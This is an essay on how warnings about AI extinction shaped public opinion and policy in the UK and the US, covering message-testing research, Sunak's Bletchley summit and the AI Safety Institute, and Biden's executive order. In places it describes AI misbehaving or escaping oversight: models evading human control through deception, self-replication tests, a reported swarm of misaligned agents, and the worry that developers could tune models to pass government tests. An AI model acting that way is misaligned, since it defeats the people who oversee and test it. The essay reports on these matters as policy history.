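Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings about extinction fail to mobilise the public, and that warnings about jobs and children would do better. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages at random and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition.

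Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk had the lowest average score. According to the paper's summary, it came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was last or second-to-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages well, but it can't show whether any of them works. One of the 18 messages has to come last even if all of them would persuade people, and the study didn't test whether they led anyone to act, for example by signing a petition. Three messages per theme is also a small sample, and one odd line about an AI therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain, which makes it harder to build a campaign on jobs.

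Internet searches provide some separate evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement came out, and the Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, after years close to zero.

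Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and take more interest in dangers they can imagine happening to themselves. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these habits affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

They also have a stake in the answer. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and the paper is openly about how to do that. But they believe AI could cause extinction and say such warnings moved them personally, so they were not trying to discredit the idea. They hope nearer harms will prompt laws, such as those on mandatory testing, audits and liability, that also protect people from catastrophe, though they acknowledge that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. The measures they hope for are close to Klein's list.

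The results provide little evidence about elites, because the respondents were members of the public. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when few voters care about an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens. A message that has little effect on most people can still matter if it persuades a few dozen people in government.

### Extinction returns in autumn 2026

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI "doomerism" had peaked between 2023 and 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). By September he was warning that, within six to twelve months, a swarm of badly aligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

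He published that warning on 12 September. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Legislators were already begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. A week later the public radio programme *On the Media* devoted an episode to the subject, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (WNYC Studios).

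Unlike in 2023, there had been a real incident, involving the swarm of agents. Nobody was hurt and it did little economic damage, but it was roughly what Klein had said would have to happen before politicians acted. Also, congressional elections were 51 days away, and voters disliked data centres.

Amodei wrote that even now companies should slow down rather than pause, and that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He first proposed a standard that companies could meet by giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, as some banks do with their supervisors. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits. It would also set explicit limits on speed, which Klein had thought a losing position.

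The White House took up the idea of checks on AI companies. On the day of the renaming order, six companies signed a separate accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary, and the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to make it binding.

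The old dispute over who was behind the warnings also returned. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know the proposed slowdown was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Lennard (2026), in *The Intercept*, revived the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

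Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* describes its writer's reaction to a report on AI that he read in October. The report came from RAND, a think tank with close ties to the American government, and overwhelmingly cited Bostrom, MacAskill, Yudkowsky, Ord and the institutes around them. He thought their reasoning was sloppy and didn't trust them, but he could not say who would be more reliable. He still agreed with the report that companies should have to show new systems are safe before releasing them. Governments had never let private companies experiment freely with munitions or nuclear weapons, he wrote, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently.

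## Why did the British government change its tone in 2023?

In March 2023 the British government published a long policy paper on AI that barely mentioned existential risk. Eight weeks later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed that risk with the heads of three AI companies, and by November he had hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test the companies' models. Downing Street would not say at the time why his tone had changed. Insiders have since described several private warnings, which makes Britain the best-documented case of a government taking up the idea of existential risk. Those warnings probably influenced Sunak more than newspapers did, although the press gave him words to quote and may have helped him find someone to run his new taskforce.

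### A box in the white paper

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) came out on 29 March, the same day as Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote that she wanted Britain to become an "AI superpower" and that hasty laws could burden businesses. The government would ask existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, but would not put them into law at first. A box about a proposed central team to monitor AI's dangers across the economy gave existential risk as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk. A researcher quoted by CSER found even this encouraging.

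The National AI Strategy had already said in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, that the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously.

Ministers don't seem to have changed their estimate of the danger much afterwards. In October 2023, Sunak still placed losing control of AI among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and told people not to lose sleep over it (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). This was close to what the white paper had said, but now he was saying it himself, at the Royal Society, a week before a summit on the subject. This fits the definition of agenda-setting quite well, since the issue had become much more important to the government, though ministers were not noticeably more certain about it.

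### Ian Hogarth's essay

In mid-April the *Financial Times* published Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI". Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and co-wrote a widely read annual report on the field. The essay opens with a dinner in London that February, where he asked a leading researcher how far away general AI was. "It's possible from now onwards," the researcher replied. Hogarth went home, thought about his four-year-old, and became angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting everyone on Earth without democratic oversight.

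He used the term "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that develops by itself and can transform the world around it. He argued that companies were approaching it much faster than they were learning to control it. The computing power used to train AI had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years, yet in 2021 he and his co-author had counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers at the main laboratories. These researchers made up about 2 percent of DeepMind's staff and 7 percent of OpenAI's. People at the companies told him privately that they had no way to slow down together. He had also found it hard to interest other investors in alignment.

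He therefore wanted governments to intervene. One of his proposals was an "Island", a highly secure facility that would be the only place where researchers could legally try to build God-like AI. They could sell a system only after proving it safe. He compared the Island to CERN, the European physics laboratory, which many governments run together without seeking a profit. In the meantime, he thought legislators should question the heads of AI companies under oath.

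The essay drew partly on earlier media coverage of the alignment argument. Hogarth used an example from Stuart Russell's Reith Lectures to show how a well-meant instruction could end in disaster. The UN asks an AI to make the oceans less acidic without harming fish, and the AI does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The essay brought Russell's argument to *Financial Times* readers who had missed him on the radio. Longreads (2023), which recommends articles from other publications, praised Hogarth's "frank and unexpectedly personal perspective".

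Hogarth also wrote about present harms, and thought governments could deal with both. He had signed the pause letter but expected the race to continue, probably until a catastrophe alerted the public and governments to the danger. On 21 May, four weeks before he went to work for the prime minister, he gave a long interview to the left-wing outlet Novara Media, titled *God-Like AI Is Closer Than You Think. Aaron Meets Ian Hogarth* (2023). In its description of the interview, Novara Media called the prospect of a self-improving machine something that "political elites have ignored".

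### Sunak's change of language

Sunak had begun to sound more cautious by then. At the G7 summit in Japan in mid-May he told reporters that AI needed "guardrails". On 24 May he met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

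TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) later gave a fuller account of the meeting. After polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to discuss the risks. He got all three to agree to let British officials test their new models before release. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that he also asked why the three men had signed the extinction statement.

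That last detail is hard to reconcile with the date of the statement, which did not come out until 30 May. Sunak may have heard about it in advance, or the two people may have mixed up two conversations. Either way, newspaper coverage of the statement cannot explain why existential threats were on the agenda six days earlier.

The government's policy changed more slowly than its language. On 31 May, Hayward (2023) pointed out in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* that the government still planned to rely on existing regulators, even though hundreds of experts were now warning that everyone could die. Twelve days later, Sunak told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about extreme risks, and announced the companies' promise of early access. He had also offered to host a summit.

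On 18 June the government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that Hogarth would chair a group with £100 million to spend, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. A foundation model is a general-purpose system such as the one behind ChatGPT. The government modelled the group on the taskforce that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Hogarth agreed to sell his stakes in companies that built foundation models.

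### Who had warned Downing Street?

Some of the people around Sunak had connections to Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's former chief adviser. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a *New Statesman* investigation based on dozens of interviews, reports that Cummings wore an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day in Downing Street, in July 2019. In January 2020 he advertised for "weirdos and misfits" to join him. One recruit, the neuroscientist James Phillips, was shocked by how few officials knew any science. When Phillips warned a group of MPs in 2021 that whoever built an AI model could give it their own politics, one of them asked what AI was.

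Cummings left in November 2020. Henry de Zoete, who had worked with him at the education department and on the Brexit campaign, later became Sunak's adviser on AI. He already knew Altman from Silicon Valley. Dunn reports that soon after arriving in Downing Street, de Zoete told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had been to the White House. The executives had warned that they did not fully understand what their models were doing or what risks the models posed. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing.

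According to Dunn, Altman also met Sunak in early 2023 and played him a convincing fake recording of the prime minister's voice. Hassabis briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat. Geoffrey Hinton warned Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, about superintelligence. Someone at that meeting remembered Hinton saying that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting", and asking what a superintelligence on Twitter could get people to do. A former official told Dunn that the government had at first worried about a "Terminator 2 scenario" in which chatbots launched nuclear weapons.

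These accounts are the best evidence that Sunak and his staff heard the warnings directly. But Dunn's sources were mostly anonymous and were recalling events from about three years earlier, and the dates are vague. He writes that de Zoete arrived in 2022, while an official biography, the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*, dates his work as AI adviser to 2023 and 2024. If de Zoete meant the best-known visit by AI executives to the White House, on 4 May 2023, his warning came after the pause letter, Hogarth's essay and Hinton's resignation from Google had all been in the news. Hassabis's briefing could have come before or after that coverage. Only Altman's demonstration seems clearly early enough to have preceded most of it, but a fake voice supports a warning about fraud better than one about extinction.

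Matt Clifford was another adviser with close ties to the companies. He ran Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology businesses, and chaired a government research agency that Cummings had championed. According to TIME, he was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies and helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023, before Hogarth's appointment. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, noted that Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company. The investments make it hard to separate the influence of advisers from that of company heads, though they don't show that Hassabis and Suleyman told Clifford what to think.

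Clifford gave MPs his explanation a few days after the summit. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 for a rumoured $60 million, and that he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. He said more investment made models more capable, but nobody could predict what a particular model would be able to do. He called this "the calm before the storm". He did not mention newspapers. But he was defending a summit he had helped organise, so he had reason to give the best argument for holding it, which may not be the one that persuaded Sunak.

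Sunak gave a simpler reason in his October speech. He said leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the technology's biggest developers warned of these risks. He then quoted the extinction statement in full, but did not use Hogarth's phrase "God-like AI". His tone had changed before the statement was published, so it is better evidence of where he found his wording than of what first convinced him.

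The companies did not all want the same thing. One former official remembered Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complaining that the government was "putting people off AI", but Sunak went ahead anyway. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seem to have had more influence over him than Meta did, but they had also warned of the danger before he was known to be interested in it.

### Did the essay persuade anyone?

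Hogarth's case is weaker evidence of media influence than the dates suggest. He published an essay in April and had a government job in June, but the government had already begun setting up the taskforce, and it announced the £100 million only days after the essay appeared. The Treasury doesn't usually approve that much money so quickly, so the essay probably didn't prompt the funding.

Hogarth's essay may have persuaded ministers that AI was dangerous, but the taskforce did not carry out his programme. He had wanted hearings under oath, strong regulation and a plan to turn AI companies into something like CERN. Sunak instead gave him a budget, access to models and the job of researching safety.

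It seems more likely that people who were already worried chose Hogarth partly because of the essay. He knew the industry and could recruit from it, and he had said in public that he feared where it was heading. Clifford also worked among London technology investors and would almost certainly have known of Hogarth without the essay. The official announcement mentioned Hogarth's annual report and his businesses but not the essay, though a government courting AI companies had little reason to draw attention to an article that attacked them.

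The essay also helped outsiders interpret the appointment. In an online discussion, Hillebrandt agreed with another commenter that the government's first announcement of the taskforce had read like "AI safety washing", but pointed to the new chairman's essay as a reason to expect better. The taskforce's purpose seems to have shifted. In May the government expected it to improve public services as well as work on safety. By the day of Hogarth's appointment, safety research before the summit was a key focus.

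### A role for Britain

Sunak also had a political reason to take up AI safety. In June 2023 he said he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home, but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, according to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023). Britain had left the European Union, which was finishing its own AI law, and most of the leading AI companies were American. Hayward reported that Britain had unsuccessfully asked the White House for something like the US-EU technology council, and risked being squeezed between the two powers.

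Dunn argues that Sunak had no choice but to offer Britain as a place for discussion, because Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and the country had no leading models of its own. A summit and a testing laboratory suited that position because they cost little and did not require the companies to obey British law. In October, Sunak promised that leading on safety would attract jobs and investment.

Ambition explains the form of the policy better than the warnings do. It explains less well why Sunak chose to focus on extinction risk, since he could have sought a leading role on AI in medicine or science instead. Both explanations could be true, because an adviser who was sincerely worried could also tell the prime minister that acting on the worry would make Britain look important.

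Some observers at the time attributed the change mostly to the public warnings. An article on Inforrm, a website about media law, said that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. The warnings were useful to him. A prime minister who talked about losing control of machines in 2021 would have invited ridicule, but by June 2023 Sunak could cite Hinton and the heads of the AI companies.

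Another idea in circulation was that the taskforce should answer to the prime minister. The Tony Blair Institute recommended this in a June report, within days of Hogarth's appointment on those terms. The decision had probably been under discussion for longer, so the report may have reflected what its writers were hearing in Westminster.

### The argument about effective altruists

In September 2023 *Politico* reported that people linked to effective altruism, whom it called "Silicon Valley doomers", were shaping Sunak's plans for AI. The following month *Byline Times* (2023) examined the taskforce's connections and singled out the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a former guest on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. Christiano had been an adviser to Open Philanthropy. When it gave $30 million to OpenAI, he worked at OpenAI and shared a home with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden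 Karnofsky. Karnofsky now advised Christiano's research centre, which was helping the government prepare for the summit. The technology department did not answer when *Byline Times* asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

The two outlets had good reason to ask about these connections, because a small group of people who knew one another advised on, funded and carried out much of the research. But Christiano joined after Hogarth's appointment, so he can't have caused the change in Sunak's language in May. He would have influenced what the taskforce tested. The taskforce's advisory board also included Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, neither of whom owed their position to effective altruism.

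Critics also complained that the summit neglected present harms. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the press had "massively oversold" the division between people worried about existential risk and people worried about harms today. Some civil society groups had attended, and the companies worked on bias too. Clifford described a demonstration by the taskforce's researchers at the summit, in which a model gave less ambitious advice when a question's wording suggested that the person was working class.

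Clifford rejected the division between short-term and long-term risk, but he acknowledged that the summit had focused on catastrophic dangers. He also said that countries still disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects counted as safety issues.

### Bletchley Park

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. Sunak had invited China despite objections, and Clifford thought getting China and the United States to sign the same declaration was an achievement. The participating countries also agreed to a scientific report on advanced AI, to be led by Bengio. Sunak had taken the idea from the UN's panel on climate change. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits.

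On the second day nine companies, including Meta and Elon Musk's X, agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Only the G7 countries and a few close partners took part. The agreement had no legal force, and Clifford told MPs that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow".

That evening Sunak interviewed Musk in front of an audience. The Institute for Government, a think tank, noted that Sunak did not challenge Musk's predictions that work would become optional and that AI would replace human friendship. In effect, Sunak was another friendly host of a long interview. The think tank still judged that the summit had achieved its aims. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* called the interview "silly" but the summit "a very good idea" and, overall, very well executed.

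### What the institute could do

Sunak used the summit to turn the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Mian told MPs that it would receive £100 million over that financial year and the next, and that the government had promised to maintain that level of funding until the end of the decade. The institute's staff would test whether models could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and whether developers could lose control of them.

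The promise of early access turned out to be vague. TIME reported that the government first asked the companies for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake, because most of their planned tests needed only a chat window. Some researchers then worried that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. The companies agreed not to keep logs, and the testers avoided typing in secrets. For example, they might ask about a harmless virus, assuming that a model that could give expert advice on it could do the same for a dangerous one.

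By early 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including some from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, said that its tests could find dangers but not rule them out. The institute often kept the results private, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had fixed the problems identified. It also could not stop a release. Sunak had changed his language but kept the white paper's preference for avoiding new laws. In October 2023 he asked how anyone could legislate for something they did not yet understand.

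### After Sunak

Labour won the July 2024 election, and that November Hassabis addressed Keir Starmer's cabinet. According to Dunn, he now presented AI as a way to cut the cost of government and grow the economy. Case remembered "real enthusiasm" among ministers who were facing budget cuts.

In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. At the same time, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic on public services. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) treated the two announcements as a retreat. The change affected work on present harms more than work on existential risk, since the institute continued to study whether people could lose control of AI. Clifford had described to MPs a test of how a model treated working-class users, and that kind of test now fitted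 the institute's remit less well.

The institute kept growing, from dozens to hundreds of staff over about two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had earlier worked on governance at OpenAI. In August 2025 she also replaced Clifford as Starmer's AI adviser, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). A year later de Zoete, who had arranged the companies' briefing for Sunak's government, became the institute's director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

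Sunak became a part-time senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted former ministers' jobs, barred him from lobbying the British government for Anthropic until two years after he had left office (*Business Appointment Application*, 2025). He said he would give his pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded. The committee noted that some of his policies could be seen as helping companies like Anthropic, but found no sign that he had made any decision in the hope of a job. He had never met the company alone as prime minister, and the only meeting on record was the one with Amodei, Altman and Hassabis on 24 May 2023.

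## What moved Washington and Brussels?

American officials have talked more openly than British ones about what alarmed them in 2023. Joe Biden's aides mostly remembered fake voices and pictures. But the toughest requirements in the executive order on AI that he signed that October concerned weapons, hacking and models that might evade human control. Those requirements resemble the AI companies' own safety tests far more than anything Biden is known to have watched or read. Politicians in Brussels quoted and responded to the public warnings, but they had started work on their AI law before the warnings appeared.

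### Bruce Reed's account

Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, led the work on the order. Days after Biden signed it, Reed told *Politico Magazine* that a meeting with Tristan Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, had hardened his view of AI. Harris once worked on design ethics at Google and became famous through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about the harms of social media.

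Few other officials have credited one encounter so plainly, and Reed had no obvious reason to flatter Harris. But he was easy to persuade, since he had advised Common Sense Media before joining the White House. That children's advocacy group had campaigned against addictive technology alongside Harris's centre since 2018.

Reed also told the Associated Press that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" by AI (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*). Biden had seen AI-generated images of himself and his dog, read some bad AI poetry, and heard a whole fake conversation that software had made from three seconds of a person's voice. He also thought the government had acted too late on social media and did not want to repeat the mistake.

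The reporters' earlier version of the story, Boak and O'Brien's *Biden signing new AI order* (2023), connects these experiences to policy. The prospect of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritise labelling AI-generated content. He also wanted to protect older Americans from phone scammers who imitate their relatives. At the signing he joked about a fake recording of himself, "I said, when the hell did I say that?", in a clip broadcast in Connecticut Public's *President Biden signs executive order for AI oversight* (2023).

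Biden also asked for advice in person. His science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, and so did his cabinet. In May he told the heads of AI companies that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to Fortune (2023). On 20 June he met a group of outsiders in San Francisco that included Harris, Jim Steyer and Joy Buolamwini. Steyer was the head of Common Sense Media and Reed's former boss. Buolamwini was a bias researcher who had never been a guest on the big interview podcasts. Harris said afterwards, in an interview carried by KALW (2023), that the group was quite diverse and included people who worked on fairness and discrimination.

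### The "AI Dilemma"

Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin had spent that spring giving a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They presented it on 9 March to a private audience in San Francisco, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Steve Wozniak introduced them and, according to The Singju Post's transcript, recommended them as the people behind a film that reached 100 million viewers.

Harris and Raskin began their talk with the 2022 survey of AI researchers that newspapers would soon quote. They asked whether anyone would board a plane if half its engineers thought it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. They then said that their talk was not about a machine takeover.

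They focused on what existing models could do to society. They called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, because software chose what people saw, and argued that humanity had lost. In the second contact, AI would also make the content. They described a scammer who phones a child, records a few seconds of speech and then calls the parents in the child's voice. In another example, Raskin posed as a 13-year-old girl on Snapchat, and its new chatbot gave him tips for a romantic trip with a 31-year-old man.

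Harris and Raskin ended the talk by arguing that companies would not fix this themselves. They said that a new technology that gives its owner power starts a race, and that without coordination each company releases its product before it is safe because it expects its rivals to do the same. They wanted to slow the public release of new models but let research continue. An official could agree with all of this without having an opinion on Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment.

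The talk travelled quickly, and in several forms:

- A podcast version came out later in March. In their description of it, Harris, Barcay and Raskin, in *The AI Dilemma*, say that they wanted to close the gap between companies' "splashy CEO presentations" and the fears of people inside the laboratories.
- Harris and Raskin were the two co-authors of Yuval Noah Harari's *New York Times* article of 24 March, which cited the same survey.
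- Lester Holt interviewed the pair for NBC's evening news. In a transcript headed *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, Harris compares the release of ChatGPT to "firing the starting gun".
- They gave the talk on a cruise ship in May, at an invitation-only gathering for entrepreneurs and investors that Summit's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) recorded, and spoke on the same theme at a festival for the well connected in Colorado, according to Aspen Ideas Festival's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

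Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, seems to have picked up an exaggeration from the podcast. Raskin told audiences that language models had silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry. Within days of the podcast's release, Murphy wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself advanced chemistry, and added, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Computer scientists objected that the model had not decided anything and had learned chemistry from its training text. Murphy could have heard the claim elsewhere, but his repeating such an odd mistake so soon is better evidence that it reached him through the podcast than a shared worry would be.

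The same test is less helpful for the White House. Reed, Biden, Harris and Raskin all mentioned three seconds of voice, but the figure came from a Microsoft research paper that newspapers had reported in January, and by the autumn it was in many articles about fraud. The comparison with social media is a closer match, though Reed had worked on the problem of social media for years and could have made the comparison himself.

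The talk was also part media and part private briefing. Harris and Raskin passed on what people inside AI companies had told them, first to invited audiences and later to the public. If Reed's view hardened in a meeting, the documentary and the television interview may have mattered mainly because they made a White House official willing to meet Harris.

### A film at Camp David

One weekend at Camp David, Biden and Reed watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden had not been worried already, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

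Hagy and Jones (2023), in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, wrote that the film had helped inspire Biden to sign. Reed had not gone that far, and his sentence implies that Biden was already concerned before he saw the film. Hagy and Jones also wrote that the order had been months in the making and that nobody had said when Biden saw the film.

The film opened on 12 July. By 20 June, Fortune was reporting that senior officials met two or three times a week about AI and wanted commitments from companies. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, publicly made those commitments on 21 July. Biden may have seen the film before the final drafting, but the policy was well under way by then.

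The film could still have made an abstract danger vivid for him, and the Entity matches his other worries better than its reputation suggests. It sinks the submarine by faking an enemy on the sonar, and later misleads the hero by imitating a colleague's voice, which a viewer who already disliked voice cloning would have recognized.

### What the order required

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave government departments a long list of tasks and companies a few duties. Its strictest section covers "dual-use foundation models", which it defines as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting weaknesses in software;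 and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Companies building such models had to tell the government what they were training, who held the finished model's weights and how they protected those weights from theft. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Until official testing standards existed, the requirement covered any tests a company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

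The reporting rules covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the government would have known who could train such a model before anyone did.

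The order was much gentler on fake voices and pictures, and it did not require companies to label anything. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on ways of labelling and detecting AI-generated content, and another 180 to write guidance. The White House budget office then had 180 more to tell agencies how to label their own official material, for a total of 600 days.

| Danger | What Biden's aides told the Associated Press | What the order did |
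|---|---|---|
| Fake voices and images | The most vivid examples | Reports and guidance, with no duty on companies to label |
| Scams | A worry, especially for older people | A promise to enforce existing consumer law |
| Weapons and hacking | Not in Reed's examples | Companies must report test results |
| Loss of control | Only through the film | Companies must report any tests for self-replication |

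Law explains some of this mismatch. Biden based the reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents make demands on industry for national defence. Guarding against dangerous weapons fits that purpose easily, but a general duty to label fake pictures would probably have needed an act of Congress.

Civil rights groups had a mixed result. In the order, the White House promised not to tolerate AI that deepens discrimination in hiring, housing or health care, building on the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" it had published in October 2022, before ChatGPT. But Boak and O'Brien found that on police use of face recognition, the order appeared only to ask agencies to review their use of it, which was less than activists wanted.

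Vice President Kamala Harris tried to address both concerns together. In a speech in London on 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley summit, she asked whether it isn't existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his health plan. She wanted "existential" to cover present harms as well as extinction, which suggests that the word had become too politically powerful to ignore.

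### Where the reporting rules came from

The item on self-replication reflects a worry that comes straight from the alignment argument, since a program that can copy itself to other computers is hard to switch off. Hardly anyone outside AI safety research had thought of testing for it. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let Paul Christiano's research centre check whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. It couldn't, and OpenAI described the test in its technical report in March 2023.

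In May Sam Altman recommended such tests to the Senate. In July the seven companies promised the White House to check whether models could copy themselves, and in October the order included the idea. At each step the idea passed between companies, researchers and officials. Newspapers covered some of these events, but officials did not need the coverage to learn about them.

Some of the drafters also knew the subject well beforehand. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, came from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had co-written a book on AI and national security, published in early 2022. Barack Obama also helped with the order, according to aides familiar with the matter cited in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023). Obama had discussed superintelligence with Musk by 2016 and had recommended Tegmark's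 *Life 3.0* in 2018, so a popular book may have influenced the order through him. However, no public evidence connects anything he read to a particular clause.

In December 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that staff at the think tank RAND had helped write the order. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biological security. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded the Georgetown centre with a large Open Philanthropy grant and later served in Biden's White House. Bordelon pointed out that the reporting rules closely matched the foundation's priorities. RAND confirmed that it had helped but denied that its donors had affected its advice.

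Officials often ask RAND for help, and Matheny had worked on biological threats long before this grant, so the grant does not prove that anyone bought a clause in the order. It does make funded expertise a better explanation for the order's toughest section than the press or the Tom Cruise film. Reed's testimony explains why the president cared enough to let a 30-minute meeting on the final draft run to 70 minutes while he was also dealing with a war and a mass shooting.

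### Altman before the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, alongside Gary Marcus and an executive from IBM. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording that sounded like him. ChatGPT had written the words, and software trained on his speeches had produced the voice. He asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender.

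Later the senator read Altman a sentence from Altman's own blog post of February 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The post recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A book's influence can rarely be traced this clearly. Altman repeated an argument from the book in his post, and eight years later the senator read it into the record.

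Blumenthal then said that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. The post was about extinction, not jobs, but Altman didn't correct him and answered that GPT-4 would eliminate some jobs and create better ones. Marcus then pointed out that Altman had not said what he feared most. Altman replied that his industry could do "significant harm to the world", without saying how.

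The warning was repeated in the Senate, but Blumenthal took it to be about unemployment. He knew how to respond to that problem, or at least which experts to consult.

Other phrases at the hearing are harder to trace to a source. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. Both comparisons had appeared in so many articles by then that he could have picked them up anywhere. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might try to kill everybody, and to tell him in plain English what rules they would make. Altman suggested outside audits, tests of whether a model could "self-replicate", and a new agency to license the most capable models.

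The pause letter, which Marcus had signed, also came up. Altman had not signed it, but he told the senators that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and did not plan to start within six months.

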